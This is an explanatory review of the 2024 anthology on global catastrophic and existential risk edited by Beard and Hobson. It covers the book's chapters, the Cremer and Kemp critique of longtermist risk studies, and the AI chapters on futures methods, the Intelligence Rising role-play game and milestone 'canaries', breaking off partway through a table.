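# An Anthology of Global Risk (2024): contents, argument and readings on AI

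## What the book is and what it contains

*An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), edited by SJ Beard and Tom Hobson, is an open-access collection of 23 chapters on dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or all of it, including pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. Most of the work comes from researchers at or associated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which opened at the University of Cambridge in 2012. The editors call their field Existential Risk Studies.

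Two terms recur throughout the book. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another outcome that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity survives and recovers. The contributors disagree about exactly how to define these terms. For the bibliography in chapter 9, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues needed a rule that volunteers could apply, so they called a risk catastrophic if it would cause roughly ten million deaths or more, and existential if it would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition Liu, Lauta and Maas quote in chapter 4, counts only outcomes that destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A collapse from which people recovered centuries later would therefore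 be existential under Shackelford and colleagues' rule but not under Bostrom's definition.

Beard is a senior research associate and academic programme manager at CSER, and works on the evaluation of extreme technological risks and the ethics of securing a long-term future. Hobson studies the militarisation of new technologies, especially biological ones, and how scientists and armed forces imagine the future. Beard wrote or co-wrote six of the chapters and Hobson one, while their CSER colleague Luke Kemp wrote or co-wrote eight. The publisher describes the book as a survey of the state of the art, but because so few people contributed so much of it, it is closer to a survey of one research community's work.

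### Publication and the age of the chapters

Open Book Publishers issued Beard and Hobson's anthology on 3 September 2024, a year after a companion volume, *The Era of Global Risk*, by Rees, Richards and colleagues (2023). The anthology has 716 pages and comes in paperback, hardback and several digital formats. The OAPEN library, an online collection of open-access books, offers a free PDF. The Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) lets anyone copy, share and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit the authors, though many of the images have separate terms.

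The book combines reprinted papers with previously unpublished work, and much of it predates 2024. Some chapters have a headnote that gives their origin. Chapter 4 began as a presentation at CSER's first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016. Chapter 3 was published in *Futures* in 2018, chapter 5 in *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science Part A* in 2019, and chapter 9 in *Futures* in 2020. Chapter 6 also dates from 2020. Chapter 12 first appeared in *Nature*, but its headnote gives no year. Other chapters contain clues to their date. The history of the field in chapter 1 stops at 2020, and the count of completed exercises in chapter 11 runs to mid-2022. In chapter 3, Avin and colleagues note that they wrote the text several years before the COVID-19 pandemic and have not updated it since, which matters because the chapter is about how catastrophes spread.

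### Part I: history, concepts and norms

The first five chapters are about the field itself: a history, a critique of its founders' assumptions, two schemes for classifying catastrophes and their causes, and an essay on why the subject needs unusually adventurous science. Beard and Hobson present them as sympathetic perspectives. The editors say the contributors share no single idea of what existential risk is or how to reduce it, but are united by a willingness to examine their own ways of working.

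### Part II: methods, tools and approaches

Chapters 6 to 11 present methods for studying an event that has never happened and that would leave nobody to study it. Chapter 6 reviews how researchers have quantified the likelihood of existential hazards, and chapter 8 surveys ways of exploring the future of artificial intelligence. Each of the other four offers a technique that readers could use.

Horizon scanning, the subject of chapter 7, is an organised search for early signs of threats and opportunities that few people have noticed. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland describe the version that conservation scientists run every year. About 25 experts spend several months reading widely, and each submits two to five candidate issues, anonymously so that a weak idea doesn't gain support because its author is famous. The group scores every candidate for its combination of novelty, plausibility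 and likely impact, which produces a shortlist about twice as long as the final list. Each expert then investigates about five shortlisted issues that other people submitted, usually outside the expert's own field. The group meets to debate the shortlist, scores it again in private and publishes the top 15 issues.

Sutherland and other colleagues tested the scanning method by going back to the 15 issues that the group had picked in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had clearly grown in importance, six had developed moderately, three had not emerged and one had had little effect. When the researchers first put the list to conservation organisations in 2010, 77% had not heard of the microplastics problem. The record is respectable, but Sutherland helped to create the method he was grading, and Wintle and colleagues say that someone still needs to look at what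 the scans missed. They also concede that nobody has tested how far scanning changes policy. Their best example comes from Australia, where a web-based monitoring system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm. The farm had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France, and further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. The Australian government responded by decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

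Chapter 9 deals with the problem of having too much to read. Shackelford and colleagues built The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a partly automated bibliography. A keyword search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, finds candidates. Volunteers read the titles and abstracts and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, uses these judgements to predict which new publications are relevant. Participants receive the predictions by email each month, but nothing enters the bibliography until at least one person has assessed it.

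By the end of August 2018, volunteers had assessed 10,001 publications, and at least one reader had judged 2,313 of them relevant. Readers agreed well about which publications were irrelevant but often disagreed about which were relevant. Among publications with two or more readers, at least one of whom had said "relevant", average agreement was 56%, on a scale where 50% is an even split. The program learns from those same labels. At its most cautious setting, it found about 96% of the relevant publications in a test set, but only 24% of what it recommended was relevant. That setting would still have cut a backlog of 2,758 unread publications to 1,258. Shackelford and colleagues recommend using TERRA alongside bibliographies compiled by hand, partly because Scopus covers few books.

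The Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), in chapter 10, lists when more than 440 states began and ended, from the first Egyptian dynasties around 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that impose rules on the population of a bounded territory and extract resources from that population by coercion. To qualify, a state also had to rule continuously beyond a single city and have authority that did not depend on one ruler's charisma. Kemp left out 30 cases, including the Maya and the Papal States, because their statehood or their dates were too uncertain.

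Kemp collected this data because very little is known about how long states last. He cites only two earlier studies. One covered 42 ancient empires and found that the risk of ending did not change with age, so an empire was as likely to end at 20 years as at 200. The other covered 22 Chinese dynasties and found a power-law distribution, in which very long lives are rare but more common than they would be if the risk were constant. MOROS could in principle be used to settle which pattern holds more widely, but not yet, because an "end" in the dataset may be the collapse of a whole society or only a change of dynasty, and Kemp has not yet separated the two. He calls the dataset a work in progress and reports no new estimate of lifespans.

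ParEvo, described in chapter 11, is an online tool for writing possible futures in a group. A facilitator supplies an opening paragraph, and each participant anonymously adds what happens next. Participants then read each other's additions, pick one and extend it, and repeat this for several rounds. Storylines that nobody continues are dropped. In one CSER exercise, up to ten people wrote for eight rounds and ended with nine surviving stories, which they then rated for likelihood and desirability. Davies, Beard and colleagues found that participants sometimes gave the same story opposite ratings, with one person judging it the most likely and another the least likely. Such disagreement would make the exercise worthless as a forecast, but its aim is to widen the range of futures for which people prepare. There is little evidence on whether it does so, because facilitators need not report what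 happened after an exercise.

### Part III: risk drivers and impacts

Chapters 12 to 17 turn from method to particular sources of danger: volcanoes, climate change, a technique for cooling the planet, bioengineering and artificial intelligence. Beard and Hobson group these under the heading "risk drivers" because they do not want readers to match each danger to a single catastrophe, since an asteroid, a nuclear war and a large eruption could all darken the sky and ruin harvests.

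Climate change gets the fullest treatment. In chapter 13, Richards, Lupton and Allwood trace how it might cause food insecurity and, through it, the collapse of societies. They reviewed the research literature by hand and recorded which causal link each study examined and by what method. They used these records to draw a causal loop diagram, a chart in which arrows join causes to effects and some arrows form loops, so that a disturbance can reinforce itself. The diagram shows the direction and estimated strength of each link and the kind and quality of the research behind it, so readers can see which links are well supported and which are close to guesswork. Global averages hide much of what matters, because whether a failed harvest turns into a political crisis depends on local institutions, trade, migration and conflict. The evidence therefore has to come from below the global scale.

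In the short chapter that follows, Beard and Kemp object to asking whether climate change "is" an existential risk. They argue that a yes-or-no answer is misleading because risk is a matter of probability and dangers affect one another. They would rather ask how much climate change adds to the total risk in a given scenario, including the risk that people respond to it badly.

In chapter 15, Tang and Kemp examine one such response, stratospheric aerosol injection, which would put sulphates into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. They sort its dangers into direct effects on climate and environment, interactions with other threats such as nuclear war, stress on natural and social systems, and a latent danger that appears only if the injections stop. They conclude that the technique probably can't be called good or bad outright, because so much depends on the world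 in which it is used.

Chapter 16 applies horizon scanning to bioengineering. Kemp, Adam and colleagues, with participants from six continents, chose 20 issues that deserve further research and grouped them by how soon they might arrive. Some are technical, such as probes that connect to neurons and the agricultural use of gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Others concern funding and regulation, such as the growing influence of philanthropists over research agendas and the regulation of genetic databases. Beard and Hobson point out that one near-term issue, rapid progress in automating the synthesis of functional proteins, has since become important. One success among 20 issues is too little evidence to judge the method, and the editors do not report how all 20 turned out.

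The other two chapters in this part cover smaller volcanic eruptions near vital infrastructure (chapter 12) and early warning signs of major advances in artificial intelligence (chapter 17).

### Part IV: policy, institutions and impacts

The last six chapters are about what to do about the risks. In chapter 18 Rios Rojas and colleagues review CSER's own dealings with policymakers and treat such work as a core part of research on existential risk. In chapter 19 Rhodes and Kemp map the world's efforts to govern catastrophic risks, compare them by the risk they address, the type of institution and how well governments have implemented them, and look for gaps. Ingram (chapter 20) reflects on nuclear disarmament diplomacy by "stepping stones", modest agreements that might open the way to radical change. Chapter 21 is about responsibility for autonomous weapons. In chapter 22 Jones, O'Brien and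 Ryan consider how and why the United Kingdom might represent future generations in its policymaking.

Chapter 23 is about universal owners, which are pension funds and other institutional investors so large that they own a slice of nearly the whole economy. Such an investor cannot escape a global catastrophe by selling one company's shares and buying another's. As Beard and Hobson summarise it, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues find strong ethical, legal and financial reasons for these funds to act as stewards of the entire economy, and examine which kinds of pressure and advocacy can get them to stop financing catastrophic hazards. Because ordinary readers may well have a pension, this is among the more practical chapters for them.

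### Aids to study and intended readers

The editors introduce each part by explaining what its chapters contribute and, in places, where the authors differ. Each chapter is preceded by a few bullet points of highlights, usually followed by a headnote with cross-references to related chapters. At least two cross-references in the book give the wrong chapter number. The headnote to chapter 3 cites chapter 20 for the map of governance, which is in chapter 19, and the introduction to Part III cites chapter 6 for horizon scanning, which is covered in chapter 7.

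The introduction to Part I closes with questions to keep in mind while reading the rest of the book. One is which community made a method, and with what assumptions and values. Another is whether a method covers the whole of a problem or only the part that is easiest to observe, and what it then leaves out. Beard and Hobson expect some readers to dismiss this as navel-gazing and think they would be wrong to. The questions also apply to the book's own contents, such as TERRA, which leaves out most of what its builders could not reach through Scopus.

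The publisher's page describes Beard and Hobson's anthology as a key resource for researchers and academics, and recommends it to interested general readers for its introductions and highlights. The page does not call the book a textbook.

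## The book's case for a broader study of existential risk, and the replies

Beard and Hobson open the book with the story of the great flood, which people have told for more than 4,000 years. In the story, a single disaster comes from outside as a punishment for human failings. One man is warned, builds a boat, and saves his family and enough animals to repopulate the Earth. The editors find much the same plot in modern ideas about catastrophe, such as stories in which a machine built in reckless haste destroys its makers, or a few survivors sit out a nuclear winter in a bunker. People often ask the editors which disaster to worry about most, as if survival depended on guessing the right one in advance.

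Beard and Hobson object that exciting stories draw attention away from duller ones, in which harm builds up slowly inside our own economic and technical systems and people survive because they have prepared for many kinds of trouble. They do not claim that resembling a myth makes these fears false. Bostrom gave a similar warning in 2002 about a "good-story bias" that makes boring scenarios seem far-fetched. Both sides distrust storytelling, but they disagree about which dangers matter most once researchers correct for its influence.

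### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), the book's first chapter, date the start of the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* and describe three waves of research since then. Bostrom and the other first-wave researchers combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism. They believed that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, so that adding happy people makes the world better. The technologies that might bring about such a future could also destroy humanity, so these researchers wanted to know how to develop them safely.

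The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that grew after 2009 and looks for ways to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members adopted longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, when deciding what to do now. They compared problems by importance, neglect and tractability (how much difference extra effort would make). The movement also brought donations, some of which helped found CSER.

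Researchers from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy shaped the third wave. They study how dangers arise from interacting systems, and many of them reject the aim of maximising future value. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, argues that the field has favoured "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline. She wants more work on "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion, which develop slowly out of ordinary behaviour. Beard and Torres place themselves in this third wave but see value in longtermist work. The waves also overlap a good deal. According to Beard and Hobson, three papers by Bostrom could represent all three waves.

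### The case for putting existential risk first

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later life. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. If future lives matter as much as present ones, most of what humanity stands to lose lies in the future. Most moral theories condemn letting humanity die out, as Beard and Torres accept, but few give the loss of future people as much weight as utilitarianism does.

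Unlike other disasters, extinction leaves no survivors to rebuild or learn from it. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom called past wars and epidemics "mere ripples" because they had not changed humanity's long-term fate. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord extend the argument to other irreversible losses. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

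Money and attention are limited, so the book uses probabilities to help decide which risks to work on first. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Researchers' best guess for extinction from natural causes is at most 0.05% per century. The two figures measure somewhat different outcomes, and Ord's is a personal judgement. But his figure is more than 300 times higher, so even a large error would leave a good reason to work on human-made dangers before natural ones such as asteroids.

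### Cremer and Kemp's critique

In chapter 2, *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp call the tradition Bostrom founded the Techno-Utopian Approach. They identify it with transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They describe strong longtermism as the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. They released an earlier version of the chapter in 2021, when Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre Bostrom had established, and Kemp was at CSER.

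Cremer and Kemp credit this tradition with drawing attention to a neglected subject. They argue that few people share its beliefs, and that researchers who build those beliefs into definitions and calculations may recommend policies that everyone else has to live with. They don't try to show that the beliefs are false. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. These figures are weak evidence of what the wider public believes, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on that.

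Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). A commenter called Rubi thought that the paper accurately described the approach it criticised, but that it attempted too much, asserted points that needed argument and ignored the answers of the approach's defenders. The complaint about breadth is fair, since the paper covers topics from the definition of risk to the Patriot Act. Another commenter replied that Cremer and Kemp did not have to refute the approach to show the harm in relying on it alone.

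Some of the paper's reviewers denied that any such approach existed, or that it dominated the field. Cremer and Kemp point out that other scholars had cited Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers a combined 1,046 times. The citations are good evidence of influence, but a scholar can use Bostrom's definition without accepting his philosophy.

### Does a definition need a theory of value?

In 2013 Bostrom reworded his definition of existential risk to refer to the potential for "desirable future development". He ties this to technological maturity, the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out the strange consequence that a billion years of equal, sustainable life without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would.

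Ord does not specify what humanity's "potential" includes. He wants humanity to reduce the danger first and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can protect a potential without some idea of what it includes. They concede that an asteroid strike would spoil almost any good future, so reducing the danger first makes sense for such threats. But it fails when a measure that some people see as a safeguard is a loss to others. For example, permanently halting a dangerous technology might reassure most people but rule out the future a transhumanist wants.

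Cremer and Kemp also wrote that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent. A commenter on the forum objected that such a future could mean the death of nearly half of all children. Someone else replied that this was the point, because some moral codes could accept it and others could not. The objection is a strong argument against living without industry, but it is also a judgement about which futures are good, so it supports Cremer and Kemp's claim about definitions.

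They propose studying the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. *Extinction of the human species*, a later academic review, also uses "existential risk" only for scenarios that could end in extinction. This narrower definition still leaves open whether the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by enhanced descendants would count as extinction. Bostrom would not have to call it that, because his concern is with intelligent life that began on Earth, but someone who cares about the existing species might.

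Surveys could show how widely people would share a definition of ruined potential, though they could not make it value-free. For instance, people with very different moral views might reject the same list of dystopias. Cremer and Kemp suggest beginning with such a list. The surveys they cite offer only early evidence. One found some overlap between the public's intuitions and those of specialists, but the answers depended heavily on how the researchers framed the questions.

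### Single hazards or whole systems?

Early researchers mostly studied one hazard at a time, traced its path to disaster and looked for a place to interrupt it. This approach gives specialists a clear task, and it suits dangers such as asteroids, which people could detect and perhaps deflect. Beard and Torres think it works only where the paths to catastrophe are few and simple.

In chapter 3, *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle, Weitzdörfer and colleagues break a catastrophe into three components. The first is the failure of a critical system, such as a tolerable temperature or the food supply. The second is a mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, such as dust in the atmosphere, a human network or something that copies itself, like a virus. The third is a failure to prevent or limit the harm, which may come from personal bias, mistrust, weak institutions or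 poor coordination between them. Sorting scenarios this way shows where different causes lead to the same problem, so one precaution might help against several of them.

The fourth chapter, *Governing Boring Apocalypses* by Liu, Lauta and Maas, instead classifies the drivers of risk using three terms from disaster research. A hazard is the event that can do harm, a vulnerability is the weakness that makes people susceptible to it, and an exposure is the way the two come into contact. Beard and Hobson explain this with earthquakes, which seldom kill people directly. People die because they live in buildings that can collapse and that stand where earthquakes happen. Other contributors use the terms differently. In Beard and Torres's supervolcano example, the vulnerability is the failure of agriculture and the exposure is the loss of sunlight. These look more like stages of the damage than conditions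 that existed before it, so the earthquake example explains the terms better.

Liu, Lauta and Maas conclude that a hazard too small to kill everyone could still lead to extinction if society were weak enough. They cite historical studies in which small shocks destabilised vulnerable civilisations. These cases make the mechanism credible but do not show that it could cause human extinction.

A volcanic eruption shows what the method adds. Ord worries about supervolcanoes. In chapter 12, as Beard and Hobson summarise it, Mani, Tzachor and Cole argue that the size of an eruption is a poor guide to the damage it does. They plotted active volcanoes alongside manufacturing centres and transport bottlenecks that the world economy depends on. Suppose that one of these volcanoes has a fairly small eruption beside a busy shipping route:

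- The hazard is the eruption, including its ash.
- The vulnerability is the world's reliance on that route, with few alternatives and little stock in reserve.
- The exposure is the position of the route within reach of the volcano.

Nobody can stop the eruption, but companies can hold more stock, governments can prepare other routes, and both can avoid building new vital facilities nearby. In Avin and colleagues' terms, the critical system is the supply of goods, the harm spreads through trade, and the failure of prevention is the lack of a backup. A supereruption would instead spread harm through particles in the atmosphere, and spare shipping routes would do little to make up for the loss of sunlight.

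A longtermist could accept all of this and still give the small eruption a low priority because they expect trade to recover. Its priority therefore depends largely on how well civilisation recovers from shocks. In his 2022 review of *The Precipice*, Baum praised Ord's scholarship but thought Ord was too confident of civilisation's resilience and too focused on the most extreme scenarios. Ord allows for "risk factors", which raise existential risk indirectly, but Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands society well enough to separate these neatly from direct risks.

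That ignorance is a problem for the systems approach as well, because nobody can yet say how much a blocked shipping route adds to the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp admit that complex assessments are harder to carry out and that researchers have made little use of the alternative frameworks. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, a later attempt to connect the two kinds of research, argues that much of the danger comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the global system itself. Its framework is conceptual and does not measure the danger. Better evidence on how societies have recovered from very large shocks would help settle the matter. So would a comparison of the precautions each method recommends, to see whether systems research finds useful ones that a list of hazards misses.

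### Probabilities or scenarios?

In chapter 6, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2024), Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and judged the methods behind them by four criteria: rigour, ability to handle uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with limited resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. In the 2019 version of the paper, they concluded that there is no uniquely best way to quantify existential risk. They want researchers to choose their methods more critically and apply them more rigorously. Their scoring was informal, so it can guide the choice of method but not settle it.

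Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had been harsher, finding that none of the high estimates of extinction risk came from a rigorous method suited to the task. They recommended combining several methods. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that even good data on smaller events are mostly unreliable for the extreme cases that matter. Estimates can still be useful despite this, but small differences between them are meaningless.

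The dispute is sharpest over expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom supposed a 1% chance that the future could hold 10<sup>54</sup> years of conscious life. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures actually multiply to 10<sup>32</sup> years, or about 10<sup>30</sup> lives of a century each, which is ten billion times the number he stated.

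Critics compare this reasoning to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you an enormous reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet maximizes expected value, however unlikely the story is to be true. Longtermists usually answer that the main existential risks are not at all improbable. Cremer and Kemp say that this avoids the question of what to do about risks that really are improbable. They also acknowledge that acting on tiny probabilities can be defended with good reasons, so the theoretical problem remains open.

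High estimates of risk create a further difficulty. If the chance of destruction stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries:

5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + … = 5

The astronomical figures therefore require the danger to fall sharply and stay low, as Ord hopes it will once humanity reaches what he calls existential security. An estimate of one in six can justify urgent action for the sake of people alive now without that assumption about the distant future. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote the paper *High risk, low reward* and discusses his criticisms of existential risk arithmetic in the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*.

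In chapter 5, according to Beard and Hobson, the philosopher of science Adrian Currie argues that researchers on existential risk should test many different ideas instead of concentrating on the few most likely to succeed. Competitive, peer-reviewed funding and the institutions of science tend to reward caution. Currie's advice is sound for discovering dangers, but a government cannot use it to divide its budget among them, which is hard to do without rough probabilities. Researchers could test both forecasting and scenario work on lesser disasters, by checking whether forecasters' probabilities match how often events occur and whether scenario groups anticipate events that the forecasters missed. Success would still be only indirect evidence about extinction.

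### Who should decide?

Cremer and Kemp worry that fear of extinction could lead governments to do great harm. They call the habit of responding to crises with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". Their main example is the threat of nuclear war, which served to justify giving the US president sole authority to launch an attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions saw more deaths, even after accounting for the disaster's severity and size. This correlation cannot show that the emergency powers caused the deaths.

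Cremer and Kemp are especially critical of Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom asks what could protect civilisation if some future invention made mass destruction easy, and considers constant surveillance of everyone through wearable cameras and microphones. He adds that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be running before anyone invented the technology. Cremer and Kemp think that this gives aspiring autocrats a pretext, and that Bostrom too quickly dismisses stopping dangerous technologies. They cite the 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification as evidence that governments can hold a technology back. Rubi complained that they had not given the case for a policy longtermists often prefer, which is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones.

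Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on policies for reducing risk, and ordinary people to approve those policies before they take effect. They argue that those who bear a risk should have a say in it, that diverse groups reason better, and that voters will block extreme measures. For the claim about reasoning, they cite Hong and Page, who showed in theory and in computer models that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. This result is suggestive, but such models differ considerably from a real assembly debating engineered viruses. In Cremer and Kemp's own nuclear example, a democracy also failed to restrain its leaders, although Cremer and Kemp would blame the secrecy that excluded voters.

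*Technocracy vs populism*, a response on the forum, argued that giving the public more control over decisions lowers their expected value on average. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that expected value is the right measure. Rubi raised the harder problem that future generations cannot vote, though they have more at stake than anyone if longtermists are right. Researchers could put the same questions about near-term risks to assemblies and expert panels and see which gave more accurate answers. The result would bear on whether democracy improves judgement, but not on whether people have a right to refuse a risk that experts consider worth taking.

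Cremer and Kemp ask the same question about the field itself. In her forum post, Cremer reported that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Several people with influence over grants, including the head of EA Funds, replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone or that they wanted to fund more of it. We can't tell from these warnings and assurances how funders actually behave. The outcomes of critics' later grant applications would be better evidence.

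Beard and Hobson note that the book's first two chapters differ on this point. Beard and Torres describe a field that is maturing and becoming more diverse, in which researchers move easily from one wave to another. Cremer and Kemp see competing groups and powerful interests that want to keep the field close to its original ethics. Both accounts may be right, because a field's ideas can become more diverse while its funding stays concentrated. By Cremer and Kemp's count, a single funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risk by December 2021. Even Beard and Torres thought that longtermist effective altruists were still a large part of the field and perhaps a clear majority.

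## The readings on artificial intelligence

The largest sum that Cremer and Kemp counted went to work on risks from AI, but only three of the anthology's 23 chapters are mainly about AI. All three date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They offer methods more than findings, and methods can remain useful after the technology changes.

### Ways of exploring the future of AI

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), the book's eighth chapter, compares the ways people have tried to picture a world with advanced AI. The original paper, which has the same title, came out on 17 January 2019. Avin thinks no tool can reliably predict where AI is going. The tools can still widen the range of futures people consider, so that fewer developments surprise them, and give them a common language for discussing which futures they want.

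The most abundant source is fiction, and Avin gives four reasons to distrust it as a guide. Writers have to entertain to earn a living, and an entertaining future need not be a likely one. Stories need something to show, especially on screen, so they depict AI as robots and neglect disembodied algorithms and networks. A few popular works get most of the attention, while many groups' perspectives go unheard. Finally, nobody expects novelists to be held accountable for misleading the public, because audiences and critics mostly judge stories on other grounds.

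Experts who write from within one discipline argue better. Economists have examined jobs and productivity, for example, and risk analysts have traced paths to catastrophe. Their predictions still tend to be poor, because each expert sees only part of the subject and has biases, progress comes in jumps, and developments affect one another in ways that are hard to see. Experts also have few chances to learn how often they are right when they feel, say, 80% sure. When they disagree in public, their audience may conclude that nothing can be done, and interested parties can exploit that.

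Avin's other methods bring in more people or more data. A survey of experts records what they believe but not why, and the experts could all be wrong in the same way. Interdisciplinary studies go deeper, but a narrow group gives a partial view and a very broad one becomes unmanageable. When governments gather evidence, they tend to avoid the most uncertain questions, which may need the most attention. Measurements of past progress are harder to dispute, but they are a poor guide to sudden changes.

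Avin concludes that people underuse realistic role-play, in which participants act as governments, companies or other parties and face the consequences of their choices. Role-play can draw on data, expert studies and stories, and non-experts can take part. But it depends heavily on the facilitator and on what the participants happen to know. The chapter makes a reasonable case that role-play deserves a trial, but offers no evidence that it works better than the alternatives. Avin also had a stake in the answer, because he had been developing a role-play about AI since 2017.

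### Intelligence Rising

This work led to a game. According to CSER's web page about it, *Intelligence Rising*, Avin got the idea from a three-person exercise in Oxford that "did not end well". The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022. Players have included doctoral students in AI and people at leading AI laboratories.

A session usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Two teams represent governments, normally the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. Each turn stands for two years. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart that shows what each advance depends on. All the teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. Play typically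 continues until someone develops radically transformative AI, whose effect on society the designers compare to that of farming and the steam engine. Another roll helps decide whether the new system is safe.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators who had helped develop the game separately listed what they had learned, then sorted their answers together. At the end of almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy a transformative system the option of waiting. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about AI safety and had argued for it earlier in the game.

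Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. In quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it could undo several turns of work. The best results came when states recognised the problem early, built up trust over years and signed agreements with strong provisions for checking compliance.

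Some of these results follow partly from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, which helps explain why governments usually fell behind. Most players came from the United States and Europe, so the game is weak evidence about how Chinese leaders would behave. The refusal to wait is more informative, because the rules allowed waiting, but players have very little to lose when a gamble fails in a game. The study also relies on the impressions of facilitators, who had filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. In 2025 a separate study of the game's effect on players was still under way.

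The designers made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates because they wanted players to take rapid progress seriously. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this faster pace proved surprisingly accurate, which supports Avin's low opinion of expert prediction.

Other organisations have since used role-play for various purposes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation of AI crises held in Washington in April 2025. A year later, the US Army brought 14 cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for its second AI exercise. The exercise was meant to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), whereas Avin's aim was to help people choose among futures.

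The exercises closest to what Avin had in mind took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, asked 15 to 20 senior officials in each country to act as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the model's developer. In the second turn, a rival model with equal abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download. The officials had no agreed threshold for when such attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

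### Canaries

To set a threshold in advance, a government has to know which developments matter. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a way to identify them in *Artificial Canaries*, chapter 17 of the book, which first appeared in a journal in February 2021. They use "canary", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, to mean an AI milestone whose achievement is a sign that many further advances, or one major advance, may soon follow.

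Cremer and Whittlestone wanted to fill a gap between two kinds of existing work. In surveys, experts estimate when some dramatic event will happen, but their answers vary enormously and don't reveal why they disagree or what would change their minds. Projects that measure current progress cover many indicators but don't systematically identify the ones that matter most for policy. The canary method starts from a worrying event and works back to signs that people can watch for now.

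The researchers first collect milestones by interviewing experts, which is called expert elicitation. They should ask about things the experts know first-hand. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist can name human capacities that machines seem to lack. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone. A larger survey can check whether other experts agree.

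Next, the experts draw a causal graph of the milestones. An arrow from one milestone to another means at least that progress on the first allows progress on the second, but the experts can give it a stricter meaning, such as that the first is necessary for the second. They may draw separate graphs and merge them, or argue over a single graph and vote if they cannot agree.

Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that every route to some important result has to pass through. These are the canaries. An invented example shows how the choice works. Suppose that the event is a robot doing all the housework, unsupervised, in a home that is new to it, and that experts agree on five milestones along the way:

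| Milestone | What it directly unlocks |
|---|---|
| Recognising unfamiliar objects | Handling fragile things; moving through clutter; noticing its own mistakes |
| Handling fragile things | Recovering from mistakes without help |
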